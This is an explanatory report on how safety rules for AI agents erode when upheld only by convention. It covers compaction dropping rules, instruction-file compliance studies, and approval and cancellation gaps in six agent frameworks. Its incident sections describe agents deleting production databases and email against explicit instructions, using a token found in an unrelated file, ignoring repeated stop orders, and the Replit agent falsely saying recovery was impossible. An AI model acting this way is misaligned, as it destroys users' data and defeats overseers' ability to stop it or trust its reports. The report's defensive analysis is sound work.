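# Safety rules in AI tools that rest on developer convention: how they fail and what enforcement lasts

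## What a safety invariant is and what can hold it in place

An AI agent is a language model that can act on other software. It reads files, runs commands, queries databases and sends messages, sometimes for hours, and usually nobody checks each step. The people who build agents rely on rules to keep this safe. For example, the agent deletes nothing without approval, code from a stranger runs where it cannot reach the company's passwords, and the program that scores a model in training never sees the model's private reasoning. Such rules look alike on paper but differ in how they are enforced. Sometimes the operating system refuses an action that would break a rule. Other rules exist only as a sentence in a manual, so nothing stops or reports a violation.

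A *safety invariant* is a statement about a system that must stay true at every moment for the system to be safe. An example from financial software, in Trail of Bits' *The call for invariant-driven development* (2025), is that no user's balance may ever exceed the total supply of a token. Chris and Rich (2026), in *AI Invariants Part 1*, rule out exceptions altogether: if a company's founder may skip the rule, it was never an invariant, and whoever drafts one has to word it so that the awkward cases fit inside. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, are more lenient with part of the rulebook. They separate hard invariants, where one violation is a breach, from soft ones, where the agent may stray if it recovers within a fixed number of steps. The rule "no agent deletes production data without a person's approval" belongs with the hard ones, since there may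 be nothing left to recover. (Production data means the live records that a business and its customers depend on.)

A *convention* is a rule upheld only by documentation, habit, review or instructions, and nothing stops a violation. *Enforcement* is a mechanism that prevents or rejects a violation whether or not anyone remembers the rule. *Erosion* is the growth of the gap between a stated invariant and what the system does.

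Conventions erode through ordinary neglect. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that used Codex, the company's coding agent, to write about a million lines of code. The team first kept its rules in one large instruction file. Lopopolo writes that it "rots instantly" because people stopped maintaining the file and the agent could not tell which rules still held. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) describes the same problem in CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that the coding agent Claude Code reads at the start of a session. Every team adds to the file, nobody deletes anything, and the extra lines make the model less likely to follow the important ones.

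### The parts of an agent

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of an agent as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

Here f is the model, p the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} the record of actions and results so far, M_t the stored memory (which includes the operator's standing instructions) and a_t the next action. The sign ~ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution. A rule in the prompt is one of the inputs to the right of the bar, so it can make a deletion less likely, perhaps far less likely, but it does not remove deletion from the actions the model can draw.

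Everything after the model's output is sampled can be ordinary software. Suppose the model outputs a request to delete the customer table from a database. The *agent framework*, the program that runs the model in a loop (many authors call it a *harness*), parses the request and passes it to a *tool*, a piece of code that can access the database. The tool logs in with a *credential*, such as a password or token, and the database checks what that credential permits. The tool or the whole agent may run in a *sandbox*, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can read, write or reach. The framework may also pause at an *approval gate* until a person accepts or rejects the request, before it reaches the database. A developer can place the deletion rule at any of these points.

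Sources disagree about whether the framework is a good place to enforce a safety invariant. Chris and Rich think it is, because the framework is standard software that behaves the same way each time, whereas the model is a "dice-rolling word machine" and cannot be a control point. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* instead groups the framework with prompts, as something that guides what an agent tries. Users can now swap out a framework's core behaviours as plugins, and NVIDIA's engineers doubt that a layer built to be modified can guard against its own modification. Both points seem right. A framework check gives the same answer every time it runs, but it may not run if the agent can edit the framework's files or reach the database some other way.

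The check also needs enough information to distinguish a legitimate request from an attack. Siu and colleagues point out that a request to delete the file with ID 13 may be either routine cleanup or an attack. The text is identical in both cases, so a filter that receives only the command cannot distinguish them. It also needs the record of who approved what.

### One rule at eight levels of support

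Programmers have long ranked rules by how they are enforced. *The Hard To Misuse Positive Score List*, by the Linux programmer Rusty Russell (2008), scores interfaces from 1 to 10 by how hard they are to misuse. An interface scores 3 if programmers have to read the documentation to use it correctly, 4 if following common convention is enough, 5 if misuse always causes a crash, and 9 if the compiler rejects the mistake. The table applies a similar ranking to the deletion rule.

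| Where the rule sits | What must work for it to hold | What a violation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | The model, at every step | A normal tool call that succeeds |
| Page of documentation | The memory of every developer who connects a tool | A tool with no approval step, which runs without complaint |
| Code review or lint rule | A reviewer's attention, or a pattern that matches the bad code, plus a block on merging | Merged code that calls the delete function directly |
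| Test | Somebody's foresight in testing that path, plus a block on release | Data loss on an untested path while every test passes |
| Check inside the framework | The check itself, on every route to the database | A deletion by another route, or while the check is down |
| Credential that cannot delete | The database's access control, and the absence of a stronger credential within reach | An error message; or, with a stronger credential, a normal deletion |
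| Type error | The compiler, and the absence of ways around the types | A program that does not build |
| Proof | The proof checker, and an accurate description of the tools | A rejected action; or a deletion that the description left out |

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* calls an instruction (the top row) "the wrong tool" for something that must never happen, because the model usually follows it but may fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions (a *prompt injection*). Anthropic's documentation of CLAUDE.md likewise describes the file as context, not enforced configuration.

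Documentation, review, lint rules and tests act on the code that developers write. A *lint rule* is an automatic check of source text; it could forbid any call to the delete function outside one module that asks for approval first. Lopopolo's team moved rules from documents into custom lint rules and structural tests when the documents fell short, and wrote error messages that tell the agent how to fix the fault. For tests, Trail of Bits recommends pairing each written invariant with a method such as *fuzzing*, which runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer could issue thousands of unapproved delete requests and check after each that the row count is unchanged. An agent with a database connection composes its commands while it runs, so no reviewer or lint rule has read them beforehand, a gap that older software mostly did not have.

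A check inside the framework can inspect that command. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short Python conditions over a tool's arguments and the state of the database. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) offers a language for the order of calls, with words such as Before and After. This suits the deletion rule well, since approval for a table must come before that table's deletion. Such checks can stop agents from finishing their tasks. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that run-time checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but that the agents often failed to find a permitted way forward within their turn limit. In one case in *Reason Less, Verify More*, blocking the forbidden action instead raised task success, because that action would have silently corrupted the data the task depended on. The effect therefore depends on the task, and a team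 has a reason to loosen a check that causes many failures. Some tools or resumed runs can also bypass approval gates.

If the agent's credential does not permit deletion, the database enforces the restriction. This relies on the idea of a *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. The paper's glossary calls an approval requirement a *prescript*, a rule that must be followed before access and that allows for human judgment. A read-only credential is stricter than the deletion rule because it also blocks approved deletions. Approved deletions need a separate service that holds the stronger credential and acts only on a recorded approval. NVIDIA advises keeping the raw credential out of the agent's reach altogether.

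A type can express the same requirement inside a program. If the delete function requires an argument of type Approval, and only the approval service can create such a value, code that skips the approval does not compile. Capability types extend this to an agent's other permissions. A credential can also restrict commands that the agent sends straight to the database, which the compiler does not check.

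Proofs now cover run-time actions as well. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a structured plan, a verifier checks the plan against the policy before any tool runs, and a monitor then keeps the agent to the plan. The agent never violated the policy on the benchmarks, and its average task success was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) attaches a proof to each action, and a small gatekeeper program blocks any action whose proof fails. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of a formal description of the tools. If that description treats an "archive" command as harmless but the real command erases the original, the action will pass the proof check and the original will be lost.

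### Complete mediation, failing closed, and defaults

*Complete mediation* means that every path to a protected action passes through the check. It was one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles in 1975, but according to Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, it "failed to thrive" while least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) became a staple of security practice. A small example shows why. Anthropic's documentation of *hooks*, scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments, includes one that denies any shell command containing "rm -rf", the usual way to erase a folder. The hook blocks those commands but doesn't cover a Python script that erases the same folder or a database command that drops a table, so data can be deleted without anyone defeating the check.

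A system *fails closed* if it refuses an action when the check is missing, broken or inconclusive. Hooks have historically let the action continue instead. In Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook blocks the action by returning the error code 2, and any other error code lets it continue, so a crash can let the action through. The "rm -rf" script uses a program called jq to read the command, so on a machine without jq it doesn't block anything. According to the unofficial guide claude.nagdy.me, newer versions of Claude Code have a setting that blocks the action when a hook fails, but someone has to turn it on. Refusing an action is not always safer, though. NVIDIA notes that for physical machinery, controlled operation may be safer than an abrupt stop.

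That setting is an *option*, a protection that is absent until someone turns it on. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used agent frameworks, provide places to attach a check but ship no safety rules of their own. A deletion check there is still a convention, because it exists only if each developer writes one. Codex's sandbox is a *default*, a protection that is present until someone removes it. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex runs in an operating-system sandbox with network access off. A user can undo this, since OpenAI also documents a "danger-full-access" mode and an approval setting of "never". An administrator can remove that choice with a requirements file that permits only the sandboxed modes, as in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

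### Why a small failure rate is not small

Let p be the chance that one action breaks the rule. The chance that it does not is 1 − p, the chance that n independent actions all comply is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.1%, this gives 9.5% for 100 actions, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 actions, p has to be about one in 100,000 or less. At p = 0.1%, a test of 500 actions will miss the problem 61% of the time.

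The formula assumes that actions fail independently at a constant rate, but there are several reasons to doubt this for agents. Suppose the model enters a confused state in one run in 100, breaks the rule on 10% of its actions in that run, and never breaks it otherwise. The average is still 0.1% per action, but a single run of 1,000 actions now has a 1% chance of any violation instead of 63%, and a run in the confused state has about 100 violations. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one violation is again about 63%. The assumption is even less accurate when there is an attacker, because someone who has found a prompt injection that works can use it every time.

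Stacked safeguards protect less when their errors are correlated. If two reviewers each miss 1% of bad deletions and their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption of independence on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran the same model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If the two reviewers' errors overlapped as much, both would miss about 0.95% of bad deletions, roughly 95 times the rate under independence, and the second reviewer would add almost nothing. Using two different models reduced the overlap, but choosing them from different vendors did not reduce it further. The 90% figure comes from one fairly small model and may not hold for others, but high overlap is what one would expect from two copies with the same blind spots.

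### Measuring the gap

*Violations per action* is the p in the formula, but published figures are more often per task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted a task as a violation if the agent removed at least one original file that nobody had asked it to remove. On file-management tasks, GPT-5, a model from 2025, did so in 24% of cases under one open-source framework and 16.5% under another. On code-writing tasks, it deleted nothing under either framework. A violation rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, framework and kind of work it was measured on, and newer models need their own measurements.

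The *share of implementations that comply* is measured by counting products. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that, of 12 agent systems, 11 record tool output but only two document a gate that requires checkable evidence before a task counts as finished. They scored public documentation, so they would have counted an undocumented gate as absent.

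Within one codebase, the corresponding figure is the share of code that follows the documented rule, such as the percentage of places that delete data where the code asks for approval first. Measuring this share repeatedly over the years is the most direct way to track erosion. The measurement requires a rule precise enough for a program to search for, and many documented rules are too vague for that.

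*Time to discovery* is the time between a violation and someone noticing it. It is close to zero for a refused action, because an error message appears immediately. A successful deletion goes unnoticed until someone looks for the records. Any average includes only the violations that people have found, so the true average is probably longer.

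## Rules given to an agent in words: the deleted production databases

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit to build a front end for a database of business contacts. Replit's AI agent writes and runs software that users describe in plain language. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing on the live system should change. SFist (2025) also quotes a standing order to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the production database the day before. Fortune (2025) put the loss at records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

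The freeze was a convention, given to the agent as text, and nothing made the database refuse commands while it lasted. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had built the whole app inside Replit, with Replit's own database and agent, so the agent that wrote the code could also change the live data. In the same post of 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces, Lemkin complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes". Those earlier violations were warnings, but they evidently did too little damage to stop the project.

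After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that also undoes database changes, and Replit did recover the data. An agent's account of its own mistake is also generated text, and Lemkin had no particular reason to trust it over the documentation.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin and promised to keep the agent out of production systems, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. The announced fixes included separate databases for development and production. An agent that ignores a freeze would then destroy a test copy rather than live data. This protection fails if the agent can reach a credential for the live database, as the agent at PocketOS could.

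### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, in which he wrote that the agent had deleted the data the previous afternoon. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

According to a summary on the site Bubbles, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single call to Railway then erased the production database in nine seconds. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the call erased those as well.

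PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but the rule limiting it to that purpose existed only in the team's understanding. Railway also accepted the token for deleting production volumes, with no confirmation step and no restriction to one environment. The team had not realised this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The task belonged in staging, but that label did not limit what the token could reach.

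TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the agent as operating with production-level access, which nobody seems to have granted on purpose. An agent effectively holds every credential in the files it can open, so a list of the permissions people meant to give it may leave out much of what it can access.

The Verge cautions that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation, so the agent's reasons for the deletion are uncertain. The token's powers and the data loss don't depend on that explanation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public thread, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). But restoring the data doesn't remove the cause. That requires a token that can edit domains and nothing else, and backups on storage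 that the token cannot delete.

### OpenClaw, February 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to an email inbox. According to Yue's post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting emails without approval. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm Yue ordered it to stop three times, the last time with "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept deleting until Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

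Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reported the loss of the entire inbox, Particle.news reported hundreds of deleted emails (*Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*), and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempted deletion. The agent had permission to delete mail, although Yue had asked only for suggestions.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost the instruction in the process. The site CoClaw notes that nobody has confirmed this independently. Yue was not certain either. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue described deleting the "be proactive" instructions in the agent's files beforehand and perhaps missing one. Later experiments make the compaction explanation quite believable, though.

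### How compaction removes a rule

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. When a long session approaches the limit, the agent framework usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, throws the old text away and continues from the summary. This is *context compaction*. In the notation of the previous section, the next action is then

a_t ~ f( · | C(p, Tr_{t−1}), M_t )

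where C is the summary. If C leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", that sentence no longer influences the draw. The next summary starts from this one, so the rule stays lost unless somebody repeats it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the inbox case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the agent tools to list, read and delete mail, asked for suggestions only, and compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Then they sent a neutral message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 afterwards. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from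 30 to 13. One likely reason some deletions remained is that a summary can also change the task. In one session it turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional mail and spam.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" and a later request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After the conversation was compacted once into a summary, violations rose to 30% on average and 59% for the worst models. Chen then swapped the models that wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model's low violation rate may therefore only reflect how well its summaries preserve the rules. In a smaller test on three models, violations rose by 50 percentage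 points for rules in a user's message but did not rise for rules in the system message, which frameworks usually do not summarize.

Summaries seem to keep what an agent needs to continue its work, which rarely includes prohibitions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The first summary after each constraint dropped 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover the first kind by rereading the code it has written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing module" may exist only in the conversation. In a separate benchmark with three anti-cheating rules, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51, even though the summarising prompt included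 an explicit request for constraints. The cheating in those runs began before the first summary, so lost rules cannot explain how it started.

Estimates of how many constraints survive vary widely. Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in real sessions, while Wang and colleagues found that 17% did under harder conditions. Wang and colleagues tested mostly small open models and placed one rule at the top of a very long conversation, often stitched together from several others. Their figure is probably too low for a current commercial tool. But even at 81% survival, about one in five constraints is lost, which is a lot for rules that protect a database.

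One fix is to store the rules outside the summary and paste them back in. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect constraints from the user's messages, which preserved over 90% of them and raised compliance to between 93.4% and 96.3% on multiple-choice tests. Chen's version added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. With both fixes, the model sees the rule again but still decides whether to follow it. At 96.3% compliance, by the formula in the previous section, at least one violation becomes more likely than not after about 19 independent decisions.

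### How often agents follow instruction files

Developers who want a rule to outlast one conversation put it in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or, for several other tools, AGENTS.md. Four studies from 2026 measured how agents handle these files and a project's other written rules.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to check whether agents' later contributions to real projects obeyed the projects' instruction files. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 automatic checks and ran four models through 500 tasks. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) looked at projects that restrict AI contributions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) ran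 1,650 Claude Code sessions, nearly all with one trivial rule, which was to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked".

| Study | Rule | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | 2,053 instructions from real instruction files | Copilot 66.0%, Claude Code 52.2%, Codex 51.2% |
| Dang and colleagues | Project rules that the agent must look up | 51.8% to 63.8%, depending on model and framework |
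| Dang and colleagues | The same rules in one local file | 56.9% to 71.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Run the required checks | GPT-5.3-Codex 4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 42%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 54%, GPT-5.5 92% |
| Yang and colleagues | Decline the work where the project bans AI contributions, with the ban quoted in AGENTS.md | GPT-5.5 10%, the other three 0% |
| McMillan | Add the comment to each function | Claude Opus 4.6 54.9%, Sonnet 4.6 67.7%, Opus 4.7 82.0% |

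McMillan's rates are perhaps the most informative, because no model could misunderstand the rule. Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, though the pattern differed a lot between tasks. McMillan also varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around, split the file and added a contradictory instruction, but none of these changes had a detectable effect. The length result is in tension with Anthropic's warning that extra lines make a model less likely to follow the important ones, although a file longer than 500 lines might still reduce compliance.

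Voria and colleagues found that agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every contribution where they applied, followed 37.3% in none, and were inconsistent on only 8.3%. An average near 60% therefore doesn't mean that an agent follows each rule a bit more than half the time. Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one contribution, but it persisted among instructions that applied to five or more. The "never" group also contains some measurement error, because only 71.3% of the checking scripts in a manually reviewed sample were correct. Still, a team could learn a good deal by testing its rules one at a time, since some may have no effect.

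Some violations happen because the agent never reads the rule. Dang and colleagues told agents in the prompt where the documentation was and to consult it first, yet the agents tried to open it in only 28.9% of runs. Yang and colleagues gave no such prompt, and their agents opened the relevant policy file in 3.5% of runs. When Dang and colleagues gave agents the rules directly, compliance rose by only about nine percentage points on average, so most of the compliance gap remained after the agents had read the rules.

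Agents seem to follow a rule more readily when it asks them to add a step than when it asks them to hold back. When Yang and colleagues sent one message naming the missed checks, between 90% and 100% of the runs that had skipped them complied. When a message quoted a ban on AI contributions and asked for withdrawal, between 0% and 23% of the offending runs complied, and GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. The ban is an extreme case because it contradicts the user's request outright, but a code freeze and "don't action until I tell you to" also ask an agent to hold back from work it could otherwise finish.

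### The case for written rules

Written rules are still worth having. A rule takes almost no effort to write and takes effect in the next session. It can also express things that no permission system can, such as "suggest only mail I no longer need". Many rules are too local for a vendor to build in. For example, Dang and colleagues found that the web framework Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, forbids it.

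Written rules also change behaviour a great deal. In Chen's tests, models took the prohibited action 47% of the time when no rule was stated, and never when the rule was in view. McMillan's comment never appeared in sessions without the instruction. Newer models often do better. The table shows a jump from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 on required checks, and another from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.7 ran in a newer version of Claude Code with different default settings. But GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, complied least of the four models Dang and colleagues tested when it had to find the rules itself. The studies only cover models up to about mid-2026, so current ones may well score higher.

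A better model would quite possibly have prevented the Replit incident, because the rule was plain and Lemkin had stated it. That is less likely for PocketOS. The model there, Opus 4.6, was Anthropic's flagship at the time, according to Crane, and it lost the fewest rules in Salle and colleagues' benchmark. A written rule could have stopped it only if somebody had foreseen that an agent would go looking for tokens and had forbidden it to use them. In Yue's case, if the compaction account is right, even an obedient model could not have followed the instruction, because compaction had removed it, though a newer model might have written a better summary.

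In these three cases, permissions could have set the limit that mattered, through a separate database, a domain-only token and read-only access to the mailbox. Read-only access would have had the same drawback for the mailbox as for a database, since Yue would have had to delete the approved mail by hand or through a separate tool. Many other rules need words because permissions cannot cover them, but even rules about style and process often depend less on words than they seem to. Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules from documentation and turned 823 of the mandatory ones into small programs, averaging 43 lines, that return the same result every time.

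## Approval and stop functions in six agent frameworks

Most agent frameworks let a developer put an approval gate on a tool instead of only asking the model to wait. They usually also let a person cancel a run or put a time limit on it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these three forms of enforcement in six open-source frameworks, and some actions got through in every framework.

### What an operator expects

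Khan writes the expectation as four clauses:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions executes.
- A rejected action never executes.
- When a run resumes, each of its actions executes at most once.
- After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further action of that run takes effect.

A *gated* action is one that needs a person's approval. An action counts as executed once the tool can no longer take it back, for instance when it hands an email to the mail server. A tool may keep computing after a stop without breaking any clause, as long as nothing leaves it.

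No vendor formally promises these clauses, but the vendors' wording implies something close to them. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, tells developers that interrupts "allow you to pause graph execution at specific points", where the graph is the whole workflow. OpenAI writes in *Guardrails and human review* that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Both sentences refer to the run rather than to one tool. OpenAI's more detailed list of steps covers only the tool that needed approval, since the run records an approval request "instead of executing the tool". Khan describes a mismatch between what operators will assume and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs.

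### How a parallel action gets past the pause

Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a $400 refund. The model replies with two tool calls in one turn, one to issue the refund and one to email the customer that the money is on its way. The developer has put an approval gate on the refund tool only. Frameworks often run the calls of one turn at the same time because that is faster, so the email goes out while the refund waits for approval. If a supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer already has a written promise of it. Khan calls this a *sibling leak*, where siblings are actions that share a step.

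LangGraph treats a workflow as a graph of nodes and runs it in rounds, called supersteps. The nodes due in a round run concurrently, and the next round starts when they have all finished. An interrupt raises an exception inside its own node. The runtime then starts no further rounds, but it lets the other nodes in the current round finish before it reports the pause to the calling program. If one of those nodes sends an email, a supervisor can't stop it, because the email is sent before the approval request appears. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action ran during the pause in 20 of 20 trials at every length.

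Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight nodes, one approval gate and one to three actions. All 577 actions in the same round as the gate ran during the pause. The 331 parallel actions due in a later round did not, nor did the 363 actions placed after the gate.

The zero out of 363 shows that an action behind its own gate does wait. In the example above, the supervisor's rejection prevents the refund, but the email, which nobody had gated, is still sent. Khan argues that an operator who requires approval before a refund means that the refund must not happen until a person agrees, and that the leak breaks this expectation. That is true if the developer has put the approval on one branch and the refund on another. If the approval sits inside the refund tool, as LangChain also documents, the expectation holds. The broader expectation, that nothing else of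 consequence happens while "the run" is paused, fails in both arrangements.

### Results by framework

Khan used no language model for the main tests. Each test was the smallest workflow that could show one failure, with plain functions as tools and a log of when each action took effect. Khan defined in advance what would count as a violation. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

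| Framework | Parallel action runs during the approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes for tools on a worker thread, no for async tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes for tools on a worker thread, no result for async tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes for tools on a worker thread, no for async tools | Yes |
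| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes for tools on a worker thread, no for async tools | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate before a tool runs | No result | Yes | Yes, and the timeout error appears only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for async tools | Yes |

CrewAI's human-input function asks for feedback only after a tool has run. It has no approval pause that an action could bypass, so Khan leaves it out of the count. The leak appeared in all five frameworks that have an approval pause. These represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. The designs schedule work in quite different ways. For example, LlamaIndex passes events between steps, while OpenAI's SDK runs the tool calls of one model turn together. A single programming mistake is therefore an unlikely cause.

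When a LangGraph node pauses for approval, which LangGraph calls an interrupt, it later resumes by running again from its first line. Suppose a node issues a $400 refund and then asks a supervisor to approve the message to the customer. When the supervisor approves, the node issues the refund again, and the customer gets $800. LangChain documents this behaviour and advises that anything a node does before an interrupt should be *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. This advice is only a convention, because LangGraph doesn't check that developers follow it. In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer describes nodes whose early steps were supposed to run exactly once. The developer's workaround was to split each node in two, which they called "ceremony forced by the runtime".

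The repeat is avoidable. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks keep the results of finished work in the saved state, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of each step, so none of the three issued the action twice.

**Cancellation.** An async function in Python hands control back to the runtime whenever it waits for something, and the runtime can deliver a cancellation at that point. A blocking tool on a worker thread doesn't hand back control this way, so it runs to the end and its action takes effect after the framework has reported the run as cancelled. JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise (its unit of asynchronous work) once it has started, so LangGraph.js acknowledges the request to abort but the action still happens. A developer could therefore make a tool uncancellable by replacing an async library with a blocking one, and few reviewers would see that change as a safety matter.

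**Timeouts.** LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions Khan tested, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the actions still took effect after it had passed. CrewAI has a time limit, but it keeps the caller waiting until the overdue work is done. OpenAI's SDK raises an error during development if the developer sets a timeout on a synchronous tool, which is much better than accepting a limit that doesn't stop the work.

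*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent frameworks, lists further ways a stop can fail. An approval prompt may stay on the screen after the stop, and a late click on "Allow" then runs the step. A framework that checks for a stop only once per step can also let a tool start after the stop. Checking before every tool start prevents this race condition but adds more checks. The catalogue recommends testing a stop in every phase of the agent's work, including during an open approval request, and repeating the test thirty times in the phases most prone to races, since a single pass may be due to lucky timing.

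Developers must also handle part of the approval process themselves. Microsoft tells them to "remember to check" for approval requests after each run of the agent. If they forget, the action presumably stays pending, which is safer than running it without approval.

### How often agents trigger the leak

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a model puts a consequential action in the same turn as something else. Khan gave ten short tasks to models from five families, 100 times each, and counted the turns that combined a consequential tool call with a harmless lookup. Among the runs that called the consequential tool, GPT-4o combined the two in 14%, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4-flash in none. The rates varied widely by task. On a cleanup task, they were 75% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama.

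These rates also depend on how the request reaches the model. Llama almost never produced the plan through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers. Khan suspected the relay was the cause, removed the consequential tool, and found that Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek never called two tools in one turn through OpenRouter, even when both were harmless. The 8% for Llama comes from a direct connection to one provider.

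For the live test, Khan ran the three tasks most likely to produce the plan with four models on an unmodified LangGraph runtime. The consequential action executed during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model produced the plan. With GPT-4o, the action also executed during the pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

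The 215 depends partly on the design of Khan's test graph, which put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one. As Khan acknowledges, a plan that called both was almost certain to let the action run before approval. If the pause had been inside the consequential tool, the tool would have waited and only the lookups would have run early, harmlessly. The figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often models produce such a plan on tasks that invite it, and of what follows in a graph built this way. It is weak evidence about deployments that gate each dangerous tool separately.

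The models produced the plan much less often in ordinary work. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. In 71 of them the model called a tool that would need approval, and it never added a harmless lookup in the same turn. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. Khan therefore calls the everyday gap *latent*, meaning that the framework permits the failure but the models mostly avoid it by habit.

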